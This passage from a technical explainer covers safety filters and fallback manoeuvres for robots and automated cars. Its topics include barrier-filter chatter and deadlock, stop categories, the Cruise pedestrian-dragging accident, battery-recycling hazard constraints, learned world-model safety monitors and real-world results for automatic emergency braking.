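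With the smallest correction, the cart would settle at 1 m/s, 35 cm behind the person. But filters that make small corrections can chatter too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how slight fluctuations near the edge of the envelope switch a barrier filter's constraint on and off, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Chatter can also weaken the safety guarantee. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) points out that the model behind the guarantee may be inaccurate when commands change this rapidly, and proposes making the filter predict further ahead.

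The opposite problem is deadlock, in which the machine stays safe but never reaches its goal. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is heading for a point directly behind a long shelf. The task controller proposes driving straight at the goal, and the filter removes the part of the motion that would bring the robot too close to the shelf. The robot therefore slides along the shelf until it is level with the goal. There the proposed motion points straight at the shelf, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. The robot could still drive around the end of the shelf, but the filter only looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. This differs from the freezing robot in an earlier section, which stopped because its program found no safe way forward.

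*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses when barrier filters cause unwanted resting points, endless cycles or motion that grows without limit. Motion can grow this way because a barrier filter controls only its safety margin. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives an example in which the margin stays positive while the rest of the machine's state grows without limit.

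A monitor that doesn't know the goal can't plan a route around the shelf, so the task controller has to learn from refusals, which is another reason to train it with the monitor on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a penalty for the difference between the proposed action and the corrected one, so the controller learns to propose actions that need little correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car. Early in training, the filter made large corrections and the car still strayed too far from its path. Later, the planner steered more smoothly and needed fewer corrections. However, the controller adapts to one particular filter, and *Turning Safety into Competence* stresses that the robot must use the same filter in operation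 as in training.

### The three stop categories

For most industrial machines, the fallback is some kind of stop. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once, and the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes engage | Nothing controls the path while the machine stops |
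| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | The control system has to work until the machine is still |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The control system has to keep working after the stop |

A Category 0 stop is attractive because it doesn't depend on complicated software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites an example in which two monitored power switches have a PFH_D of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. It is much harder to show that a program is this reliable. But the figure measures only how reliably the switches cut the power, not whether people are safe afterwards.

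### When stopping does harm

Suppose a robot arm is pressing someone's hand against a table when the monitor stops it. If the arm has compressed the hand by 2 mm, and the hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm as in an earlier example, the arm is pushing with 150 N. A category 0 stop locks the joints' brakes and leaves the hand under that force. Backing away by a few millimetres would release the hand, but the arm needs power to do this, and the monitor has to check that nobody has reached in behind the arm.

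Cutting the power can also make a gripper open. A 2 kg tool that falls 1 m lands with about 20 J, roughly 40 times the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact with the hand. Springs can keep the gripper closed without power, but they would also keep hold of a trapped finger, so the right response depends on what is in the gripper.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a robot carrying a hot drink and cites a test of an arm carrying water. The arm stopped in 0.73 s when its controller ignored the movement of the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. With a controller that accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3°. A person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 22 cm closer in the extra 0.14 s, so the monitor would have to start the gentler stop earlier.

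The difference is larger for the cart. During steady braking at 2 m/s², the liquid in a cup 8 cm wide rises by about 8 mm at the front, and sloshing can lift it further. Braking at 1 m/s² halves the rise but doubles the stopping distance from 1 m to 2 m. The stop also takes 2 s instead of 1 s, so a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m instead of 1.6 m. The cart therefore has to start braking when the person is 5.2 m away instead of 2.6 m.

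The monitor therefore needs information about the drink before anyone comes near. If a person steps out too close for a gentle stop, Tsai and colleagues say the robot should avoid the person first and then limit the spill. They also argue that a robot is still responsible for what it is holding after it refuses a task. A robot that can't deliver a drink should put it down somewhere stable, which they call "safe non-completion". Their household cases are thought experiments, and the water test used a fixed arm on a single trajectory.

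### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged walking robot falls over if its motors lose power. If a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 200 J. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, written by engineers at Siemens, calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid has to keep balancing after a stop, so its software, sensors and motors must go on working, whereas conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine without power is safe.

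Braking harder doesn't always make a humanoid safer, because an abrupt stop can topple it. If the order to stop comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put the foot down before it can stand still. The Siemens engineers measured mechanical stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 s on a Unitree G1 robot. With detection and the measured radio delay included, they give a worst case of about 1.1 s. With the longest radio delay that the system tolerates before it stops the robot anyway, the total is almost 1.3 s, in which a person can walk 2 m.

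The engineers also interrupted the robot's communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced stop every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. This is encouraging, but a robot that falls in one stop out of five could plausibly also succeed twelve times in a row. The engineers tentatively compare this stop to category 1, but it fits the definition of category 2 better as long as the power stays on.

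A monitor for a humanoid robot has to predict whether the robot could still stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the term "safe-stoppable envelope" for the set of states from which it can. They recorded a G1 robot as it carried objects, then simulated an emergency stop from many of the recorded states. They trained a neural network on the results to estimate the chance that a stop would succeed, so the monitor can trigger the stop before that chance becomes too low.

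In many of the failed stops, the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something. The fallback moves the arms to a standard posture regardless of the surroundings, so it was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down an object.

On five new recordings from the physical robot, the network flagged 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, and wrongly flagged 30% of those from which it would succeed. The labels for these states also came from simulated stops. If the robot's foot grips the floor too well, braking can tip the robot over. In a separate simulation, higher friction reduced the share of dangerous states the network flagged from 88.8% to 74.7%.

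With a stricter threshold, the network recognised over 99% of the dangerous states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies safety integrity level 2, a grade for industrial safety functions. The later Siemens paper, which shares three authors with theirs, says that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. This more cautious view is better supported, because accuracy on simulated states doesn't measure the rate of dangerous failures in operation, and the result with higher friction shows that accuracy can drop quickly.

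### Cars and the minimal risk condition

An automated car that can't continue its journey is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

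Stopping in a live lane can be dangerous. Suppose traffic is moving at 20 m/s at night. A driver who takes 2 to 3 s to respond to a stationary car and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 73 to 93 m to stop. If the car has stopped 60 m beyond a bend, the driver will hit it. Pulling over avoids this but requires the car to keep moving, possibly with damaged equipment.

Cruise's cars had several fallbacks for technical faults, depending on how much of the system still worked. A car with a moderate fault pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and steered away from places such as junctions. If it had lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, a separate set of rules determined which manoeuvre the car made, such as pulling over or an emergency stop.

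### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the authorities and Exponent to analyse the technical causes. The table combines Exponent's timeline with details from Koopman's reconstruction.

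| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly identifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
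| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

The car moved a second time because its software misjudged where it had been hit. The software inferred the point of impact from the positions of nearby objects just before contact, when the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. It concluded that something had struck the car's side, so it pulled over, as its rules for side collisions required. If it had classified the collision as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop.

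A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The car stopped dragging the pedestrian only because her body was holding back a wheel. Koopman says it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

California's vehicle authority suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Because Cruise commissioned the investigation, Koopman advises readers to assume that the investigation's reports present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, on the main technical point, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

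### What the car would have had to predict

The first impact was hard to avoid. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. An earlier prediction would have given the car more time. Almost five seconds before the impact, its software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car were already consistent with a collision. The software compared each path with the car's own route, but didn't predict what would happen if the pedestrian and the other car collided.

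The second movement was easier to prevent. A monitor that checked the pull-over only against the objects it was tracking would have approved it, because it had lost track of the pedestrian. A monitor that tracks everywhere an unseen person could be, like the one for hidden people in an earlier section, would have had to refuse any movement until somebody found her. She had been directly in front of the car, and its sensors couldn't rule out that she was underneath it.

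Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but didn't recognise them as part of a person or track them. Better recognition would have helped, but the safer rule doesn't depend on it, because the monitor treats a person it can no longer locate as possibly under the car.

The car would not have had to wait long for help, because the remote assistants connected about three seconds after it first stopped. One of them later reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for such help after a collision and move only when the position of every vulnerable road user is certain, including anyone who may be underneath. Koopman also suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly.

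### What a sound fallback needs

A fallback has to end in a state that is safe for the people nearby. The general proof in the second section assumes that the fallback can keep the machine out of the failure set forever. A stationary machine doesn't always meet this condition, though designers often assume it does. An arm may have stopped on a trapped hand, or a car on top of a person. Designers therefore have to include continuing harm in the failure set, as well as the collision that starts it.

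The machine also has to reach that state in time. The monitor must allow for the total time from detecting the danger to finishing the manoeuvre, and update that time when the load, the floor or the robot's posture changes. For the cart with the drink, the monitor must base its calculation on the gentle stop as soon as someone puts the cup on board.

Finally, the monitor has to check the fallback against the actual scene. Sun and colleagues' robot hit objects with its upper body because its standard posture didn't account for them, and the Cruise car pulled over using a wrong position and a wrong map. A monitor should simulate the fallback as carefully as the proposed action and treat places it can't observe as possibly occupied. Staying still is often the better choice when the monitor lacks information, but not if the machine is on a level crossing with a train approaching.

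Sometimes no single manoeuvre meets all these conditions. A car in a live lane can stop first, wait for a person to confirm that nobody is underneath, and then pull over. Each stage needs its own check, because a state that is safe for ten seconds may not be safe for ten minutes. If every available manoeuvre would hurt someone, the monitor can only choose the one expected to do the least harm.

Engineers can test these choices before anyone is at risk. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points in its task and checking whether its response matches an exit plan approved in advance. Tests of a household robot should include withdrawing permission while it is carrying a full cup, and tests of a car should include doing so after a collision that leaves a dummy underneath.

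## Can a monitor catch hazards that no distance or speed limit describes?

Most of the failures so far have been collisions, which a monitor can predict from positions and speeds. Other hazards involve no collision. For example, a robot that takes apart used batteries may carry a spanner over a charged cell. However slowly the robot moves, the spanner can short-circuit the cell if it comes close to both terminals at once, but not if it is near only one.

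An engineer who knows about this hazard can still write it as a constraint. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared two main ways of doing so. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from the carried part to the two terminals, and ρ the safety margin. A conventional keep-out rule protects each terminal separately:

refuse if min(d₁, d₂) ≤ ρ

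A combined constraint describes the short circuit itself:

refuse if max(d₁, d₂) ≤ ρ

With a margin of 20 mm, if a part is 5 mm from one terminal and 45 mm from the other, the keep-out rule blocks the movement but the combined constraint allows it. If the distances are 5 mm and 15 mm, both block it. The combined constraint never blocks a washer 8 mm wide when the terminals are 50 mm apart, because the washer is always at least 21 mm from one of them.

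The combined constraint can therefore leave the robot much more freedom than the keep-out rule. When Cao and colleagues applied both to recorded movements at six simulated workbenches, the combined constraint would have blocked 0.2% of the actions, compared with 10.9% for the keep-out rule.

### Testing the battery filter

The tests used a simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter predicted the position of the carried object three control steps ahead. At first the filter had nothing to prevent, because the arm carried everything well above the terminals. The researchers then raised the terminals into the arm's path. Without a filter, the arm brought its load within 20 mm of both terminals in 26.9% of these runs.

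Both rules reduced this to 1.6%, and the arm completed about as many tasks under either one. The keep-out rule needed a 10 mm margin to do this, and the combined constraint needed 20 mm. The combined constraint's extra precision didn't help here, because a load heading for both terminals comes close to one of them first, where a keep-out rule can already stop it. That precision should matter more when the robot has to touch one terminal, for instance to unbolt a cable, since a keep-out rule would forbid the job. The tests didn't include such a task.

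The response to a refusal made a much larger difference. The table gives the results for the combined constraint with a 20 mm margin, from 192 runs per response.

| Response to a refused action | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Make a small correction with a barrier condition | 46.9% | 14.1% |
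| Search for an allowed action close to the proposed one | 50.0% | 21.9% |

An arm that holds still often gets stuck, because the task controller keeps proposing the same movement. Small corrections leave the load near the edge of the forbidden region, where it can easily slip in. Even a position just outside that region may not be safe, because this filter looks only three steps ahead and assumes that the load doesn't turn. With a true safety envelope, positions at the edge would be as safe as those in the middle. Earlier sections recommended changing as little as possible to remedy chatter, but that advice depends on having a sound envelope.

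Cao and colleagues also tested the filter with inaccurate measurements. With the keep-out rule, a typical error of 20 mm in the position of each terminal raised the hazard rate to 9.4%. An error of only 10 mm in the size of the load raised it to 12.0%, because underestimating the load's size makes the distances to both terminals look too large. A contact detector did not help, because two thirds of the hazardous approaches involved no contact. The study used no real battery and no model of the electrical fault, so it shows only how well the filter keeps a load away from two points, given good measurements of both.

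### Why robots with learned controllers need a separate monitor

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a type that Gao and colleagues describe as connecting visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions. A user can ask the robot to put a mug on the rack, and the model computes the movements from camera images. This makes robots far more flexible, but it also exposes them to hazards that no engineer has listed for the job.

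Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, point out that the demonstrations used to train such controllers rarely contain collisions, slips or dropped objects, and that the training doesn't score risk. Whether a movement is dangerous also depends on the surroundings. In one simulation, they ran two fixed sequences of commands with the objects in different places, and the robot made contact with something in 79 of the 160 runs.

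A separate monitor can check the movement itself without changing the controller. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CSF* that retraining the controller to stop producing dangerous movements can also alter harmless ones that depend on the same parameters. Checking only the user's instruction is not enough, because a misleading instruction can pass the check and an innocent one can lead to a dangerous movement.

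### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Nobody can easily write down, in terms of joint angles and distances, when an open bag of sweets is about to spill. But anyone can recognise a spill in a picture. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used this to apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method that computes whether failure is still avoidable, to camera images. The filter, which they call a latent safety filter, works as follows:

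1. A neural network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state.
2. Another network learns from recorded robot runs how an action u changes z. The recordings include successes, random movements and failures. The two networks together form a world model.
3. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures. Its output ℓ(z) is negative for a failure and serves as the margin of safety.
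4. A program computes the value V(z), the smallest margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on.
5. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If the value there is too low, the filter executes the action with the highest value instead.

With f for the learned prediction of the next latent state, the value satisfies

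V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over u of V(f(z, u)) }.

This is the same recursion used to compute the cart's envelope, except that no opponent chooses disturbances. The latent state contains too many numbers to compute V on a grid, so another network learns to approximate V by trying actions in the world model instead of on the real robot.

Suppose the margin is 1 for an upright bag, 0.5 for a tilted one, 0.1 for one tipped so far that the sweets have begun to slide, and −1 after a spill. From the tilted position the robot can still straighten the bag, so the value there is 0.5. Once the sweets are sliding, every action ends in a spill, so the value is −1 although the margin is still positive. The filter therefore blocks any action that would tip the bag that far. A classifier that checked only the next picture would allow it, because nothing has spilled yet.

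In simulation and on a physical arm, the filter guarded against hazards such as spilling the contents of a bag or toppling objects, whether a learned controller or a human operator was in control. However, its value function reflects the learned world model, which may not match the real world. If no recording shows someone turning the bag upside down, the model may predict that the contents stay inside.

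*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this problem by training several prediction networks and measuring how far their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure. The recursion also steers the robot away from actions that would make such a state unavoidable. The filter could block the robot from turning the bag over because the result is unfamiliar, even if it has not learned that sweets fall out.

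Treating anything unfamiliar as dangerous is a sensible precaution, and it is the closest these filters come to protecting against hazards that nobody foresaw. But it also stops the robot from doing harmless new things. It is unreliable too, because networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction, and the filter then cannot detect the error.

### Predicting the outcome of each movement

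The monitor from Shan and colleagues checks one short sequence of movements at a time, rather than computing a value for the whole future. It is designed for world-action models, which generate video of the near future together with the robot's commands.

The model proposes 16 commands, which take about a second to carry out. Its video part then generates a small picture of how each camera's view would look after those commands. A separate network, Safe-Guard, uses the current and predicted pictures, the arm's position and the commands to give a risk score to each command and to the whole sequence. If the highest score reaches a threshold, typically 0.4, the robot backs away towards the point where its last accepted sequence began. The robot stops after three rejected sequences in a row.

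To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered recorded demonstrations to make them go wrong, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table or opening the gripper slightly while it carried something. They ran the altered movements, mostly in simulation, and labelled each one by what happened. This produced 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

Shan and colleagues tested versions of Safe-Guard with and without predicted pictures on 1,600 sequences that the robot's own controller had proposed. The pictures raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe sequences allowed, from 80.2% to 85.3%, and took 29 milliseconds to generate. In a related test, the gain was 7.9 percentage points for objects that slipped or fell and 2.6 points for collisions. The commands largely determine where the arm will go, and so whether it will hit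 something, but they don't show whether a grip will hold.

Better video would bring limited further gains. A much larger video model raised the accuracy to 87.2% but took 640 milliseconds. Even when Safe-Guard received the simulator's true picture of the outcome, it reached 89.9%.

The researchers then let the monitor intervene while the robot worked. Hazards occurred in 27.0% of 400 simulated trials without the monitor and in 10.8% with it, and the robot completed slightly more tasks with it. On four tasks missing from Safe-Guard's training, the hazard rate fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3%.

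The tests of Safe-Guard on a physical arm also included three hazards: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach that was too low. Without a monitor, a hazard occurred in 43 of 60 runs. A collision check based on a depth camera reduced this to 19, and Safe-Guard reduced it to 6. Safe-Guard also intervened in 3 of 60 runs where there was no hazard. For these tests, it needed 258 extra examples from the physical robot, checked by a person. With a version trained only in simulation, 25 hazards still occurred.

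### Could a general-purpose AI model do the checking?

Large general-purpose models have learned a great deal about knives, glasses and hot pans, but the ten that Shan and colleagues tested judged proposed movements less accurately than Safe-Guard. Given the current pictures and the commands for 300 movements, the best of the ten reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 94.2% for Safe-Guard. In one group of questions, the robot made the same cut each time and only the position of a person's hand varied. Seven of the ten models flagged at least 86% of the harmless cuts, apparently reacting to the knife rather than the position of the hand.

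This comparison favours Safe-Guard because it had trained on the same kinds of hazard. When the researchers gave GPT-6-Astra the predicted pictures, a drawing of the gripper's path, the rules and some examples, its score rose from 72.5% to 81.0%. On tasks that were new to Safe-Guard, it came within 2.6 points of Safe-Guard's score. Speed is the bigger obstacle for the general models, which typically took 21 to 48 seconds to answer with all these inputs, while the robot needs a decision about every second. They may be more useful before the robot starts, for suggesting what could go wrong.

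### The same movement can be safe or dangerous

Kicking a ball and kicking a person take nearly the same movement, so no limit on the movement alone can distinguish them. Contextual Safety Filtering, a filter from Yang and colleagues, uses the user's command and what is in the scene to select which rules apply. It works with programs that turn a written command into whole-body motion for a humanoid robot.

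Each rule names an unsafe behaviour and whom to protect from it, such as striking a child. The motion program itself generates one motion that shows the unsafe behaviour and another that carries out a harmless version of the current command. The difference between the two gives a direction in which motion becomes more dangerous. The filter uses a control barrier function, a constraint that limits how fast a safety margin may shrink, to remove the part of the proposed motion that goes in this direction.

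Suppose two numbers could describe a motion: how far the fist reaches forward and how high the knee rises. The harmless example is (10 cm, 0 cm) and the unsafe one is (60 cm, 0 cm). If the program proposes (40 cm, 20 cm), the smallest correction pulls the fist back to 10 cm and leaves the knee at 20 cm. The real calculation works the same way but uses many more numbers, 417 per pose for one of the programs tested.

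A rule becomes active if the command resembles an unsafe behaviour, or if the camera detects someone the rule protects. For example, if a person is in view, the filter blocks the seemingly harmless command to punch a wall.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on four motion programs, using 28 pairs of unsafe and harmless commands. The rate of dangerous movements fell by 90% on three of the programs and by 80% on the fourth. Between 88% and 100% of the harmless motions either stayed essentially the same or moved closer to the harmless version of the command. The test counted bursts of fast movement with an outstretched limb as dangerous, whether or not they would have hit anyone. The filter chose the right rule every time, but it was given a list of who was present, so the test did not measure how well a camera would recognise people.

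Yang and colleagues did use a camera in their tests on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot began to punch or kick an object, a person came into view, and the filter replaced the rest of the motion before the robot completed the strike. They don't report the number of trials. The filter doesn't change the robot's walking path, so the robot could still walk into someone and would need a distance-based monitor as well.

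### Touching one switch but not the next

Context can also determine which contact is allowed. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered a G1 humanoid that had to operate one of two neighbouring switches, and touching the other one was a failure.

This system interprets the scene without a learned model. While the robot stands still, someone marks the switches and the wall in its camera image, and a program fits boxes around them. The operator then selects a switch, and the program removes that switch's box from the list of obstacles. In every control cycle, a barrier filter keeps the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the remaining boxes and otherwise passes the operator's commands unchanged.

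In each of 12 attempts, the operator first tried to use the chosen switch and then deliberately steered the tool towards the wrong one. The robot never operated the wrong switch. It operated the correct one in ten attempts, and the operator attributed the other two failures to the arm's limited reach. Because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands, the measured distance to the forbidden box fell below the 5 cm limit, but by at most 1 mm.

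This is a good result for a small trial, though 12 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The switches were also not live. In one attempt, the tool moved past the edge of the box to a position where the program could no longer calculate the constraint. The arm then stayed still for 61 seconds until the operator told it to return.

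Removing the whole target from the obstacles can permit unwanted contact. In a separate simulation, a humanoid had to press a button with its index finger. When the filter allowed any contact with the button and its guard, the middle finger pushed against the guard with 8 N or more of force. A stricter version allowed only the tip of the index finger to touch the button and also limited how the finger could move. With this version, the robot completed all nine runs without unwanted contact, compared with five of nine without a filter.

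### An accuracy is not a guarantee

Safe-Guard was 85.3% accurate in that test but detected only 74% of the hazards, missing about 25 of 96 dangerous sequences. Shan and colleagues state that it gives no safety guarantee.

They examined every sequence proposed in 400 simulated trials with another version of Safe-Guard. It refused 146 of the 178 hazardous sequences and accepted the other 32. Those 32 were about one in 290 of the 9,270 sequences it accepted, or roughly one for every five minutes of movement. Many of these hazards would be minor, because the count includes grazing contacts with objects, and no people were present. Even so, one every five minutes is far more frequent than the one dangerous failure per million hours that an earlier section gave for safety functions near people. Most of the refusals were also unnecessary, since only 22% of the refused sequences would have caused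 a hazard.

Even when Safe-Guard judged the next second correctly, 39 of the 400 trials still contained a hazard. In 12 of them, an accepted sequence caused an accident after it ended, such as an object toppling after the robot had put it down. Another two hazards began while the robot was retreating or stopping. A predictive shield is designed to prevent both kinds of hazard, because it approves an action only if the fallback will still be safe afterwards. Safe-Guard doesn't check the fallback, so the induction argument from the second section doesn't apply to it, however accurate its predictions are.

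The monitor also performs worse on unfamiliar hazards. Shan and colleagues left one kind of hazard at a time out of the training, then tested the monitor on that kind. It detected 61.3% of these hazards on average, but only 44% of cases in which an object slowly slipped from the gripper. Shan and colleagues also warn that the controller and the monitor use the same video model, so if that model can't depict a certain accident, the robot may propose a movement that causes it and the monitor may accept that movement.

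Tsai and colleagues give an example of a hazard that most of the monitors described so far would miss. A household robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it to the floor. Neither a distance limit between arm and pitcher nor a rule against striking people would prevent this. A world model might predict the fall if its training included cords that drag things along, but without that prediction the robot has no constraint that covers the accident.

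Other hazards don't show in the current picture. In another example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and an interruption stops it from rinsing the cloth properly. If someone later asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair, the folded cloth may look clean. The monitor would have to keep the cloth recorded as dirty until there is evidence that it's clean, and a completed step in the robot's plan is not enough evidence.

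### Combining learned and verified parts

The obvious compromise is a monitor in which a learned part recognises hazards and a simpler part, which engineers can verify, enforces the limits. Shan and colleagues tested this combination in the same 400 trials by adding a geometric check that calculated where the arm would go and whether it would hit anything. The table shows how many trials had a hazard, grouped by the type of the first hazard. The three monitors refused about the same share of movements.

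| Monitor | Collision | Object slipped or fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Refuse if either one objects | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric check prevented most collisions but hardly any falls, because you can't tell from geometry whether a grip will hold. Combining the check with Safe-Guard was only slightly better than using Safe-Guard alone. However, the researchers had to make Safe-Guard less sensitive when they added the check, to keep the share of refusals constant, so a designer who accepted more refusals might gain more from the combination. The check also used exact positions for every object, which a real robot would have to estimate.

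The stronger argument for the combination is that if the learned part can only add restrictions, its mistakes can't weaken the verified limits on distance and speed. The robot might drop a cup because Safe-Guard overlooked a loose grip, but it would still stop before reaching a person, provided that the assumptions behind those limits hold. If the learned part can also remove restrictions, the guarantee also depends on the learned part being right. A program that decided by itself which switch was the target, and so which obstacle to ignore, could send the tool straight to the wrong switch. Liu and colleagues leave that choice to the operator.

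Extra restrictions can also do harm if they block the fallback. A learned rule against spilling a hot drink might stop a vehicle from braking hard enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The verified part should therefore always be able to use its fallback, even when this breaks a learned rule.

Enforcing rules is also easier than working out what they should be. Yang and colleagues prove that, with an exact solution, each correction keeps a motion within its active rules or moves it closer to them. But the proof concerns the numbers that describe the motion, so it can't show that the rules cover everything that would hurt someone. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred rules from its camera images and then enforced them. The remaining failures happened because the robot misread the scene or put a boundary in the wrong place, not because it violated a correct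 boundary.

A verified checker helps with a hazard like the lamp cord only after something has recognised that the cord matters. A model with broad knowledge of households could flag the cord as a possible hazard before the robot moves, and the monitor could then forbid any movement that pulls it tight. If the cameras can't show whether the cord runs through the handle, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot look from another angle or ask the user before it touches the lamp.

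## What has happened where predictive monitors are in use?

Automatic emergency braking is the predictive monitor most widely used near people. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* describes a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not. The task controller is usually a human driver, and the fallback is a hard stop. Nearly all new cars in the United States have it, so researchers can look for its effect in millions of crash reports, and no other monitor described so far has a comparable record.

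### Time to collision

A simple way to predict a crash is to calculate the time to collision, which is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Many systems respond in stages, first warning the driver and then braking.

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary car. Its system warns the driver when the time to collision is 2.5 s and brakes at 1.4 s, though real thresholds differ between manufacturers. The warning comes 37.5 m from the other car. A driver who responds one second later and brakes at 6 m/s² stops almost 4 m short of it. If the driver does nothing, the system triggers full braking at 21 m. The brakes take 0.3 s to act and then slow the car at 8 m/s², so it stops about 2.4 m short.

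At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the same thresholds trigger braking too late, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 14 m/s. To stop in time, the system would have to brake at a time to collision of about 1.9 s. But a driver can move 2 m sideways in about 0.9 s with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², whatever the car's forward speed. Many drivers who are about to change lanes have not yet done so at 1.9 s, so the system would brake unnecessarily.

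Time to collision also doesn't account for what the car in front might do. If two cars travel at 20 m/s only 5 m apart, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model for automated cars in an earlier section, requires a gap of at least 22 m for all the braking rates considered there. A system that relies on time to collision doesn't keep the car inside a safety envelope, so the proofs in earlier sections don't apply to it.

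### Rear-end crashes

The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used police reports from 16 states and equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers. The table shows how much lower crash rates were for vehicles with the relevant braking system, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

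| Crash | All severities | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Front of car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

In the second row, "all severities" excludes crashes without a reported injury, because police records miss many of them. The reduction in rear-end crashes rose from about 45% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to about 52% for those of 2021 to 2023. The reduction was smaller in the dark and on wet or icy roads. PARTS suggests that the benefit is smaller for the worst crashes because these often involve high speeds or impaired drivers.

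The researchers compared how often a car ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into it from behind. They used the second number as a measure of time spent in traffic because they did not know how far most of the cars had driven. If cars with the system hit the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, and cars without it did so 100 times, the estimated reduction would be 50%.

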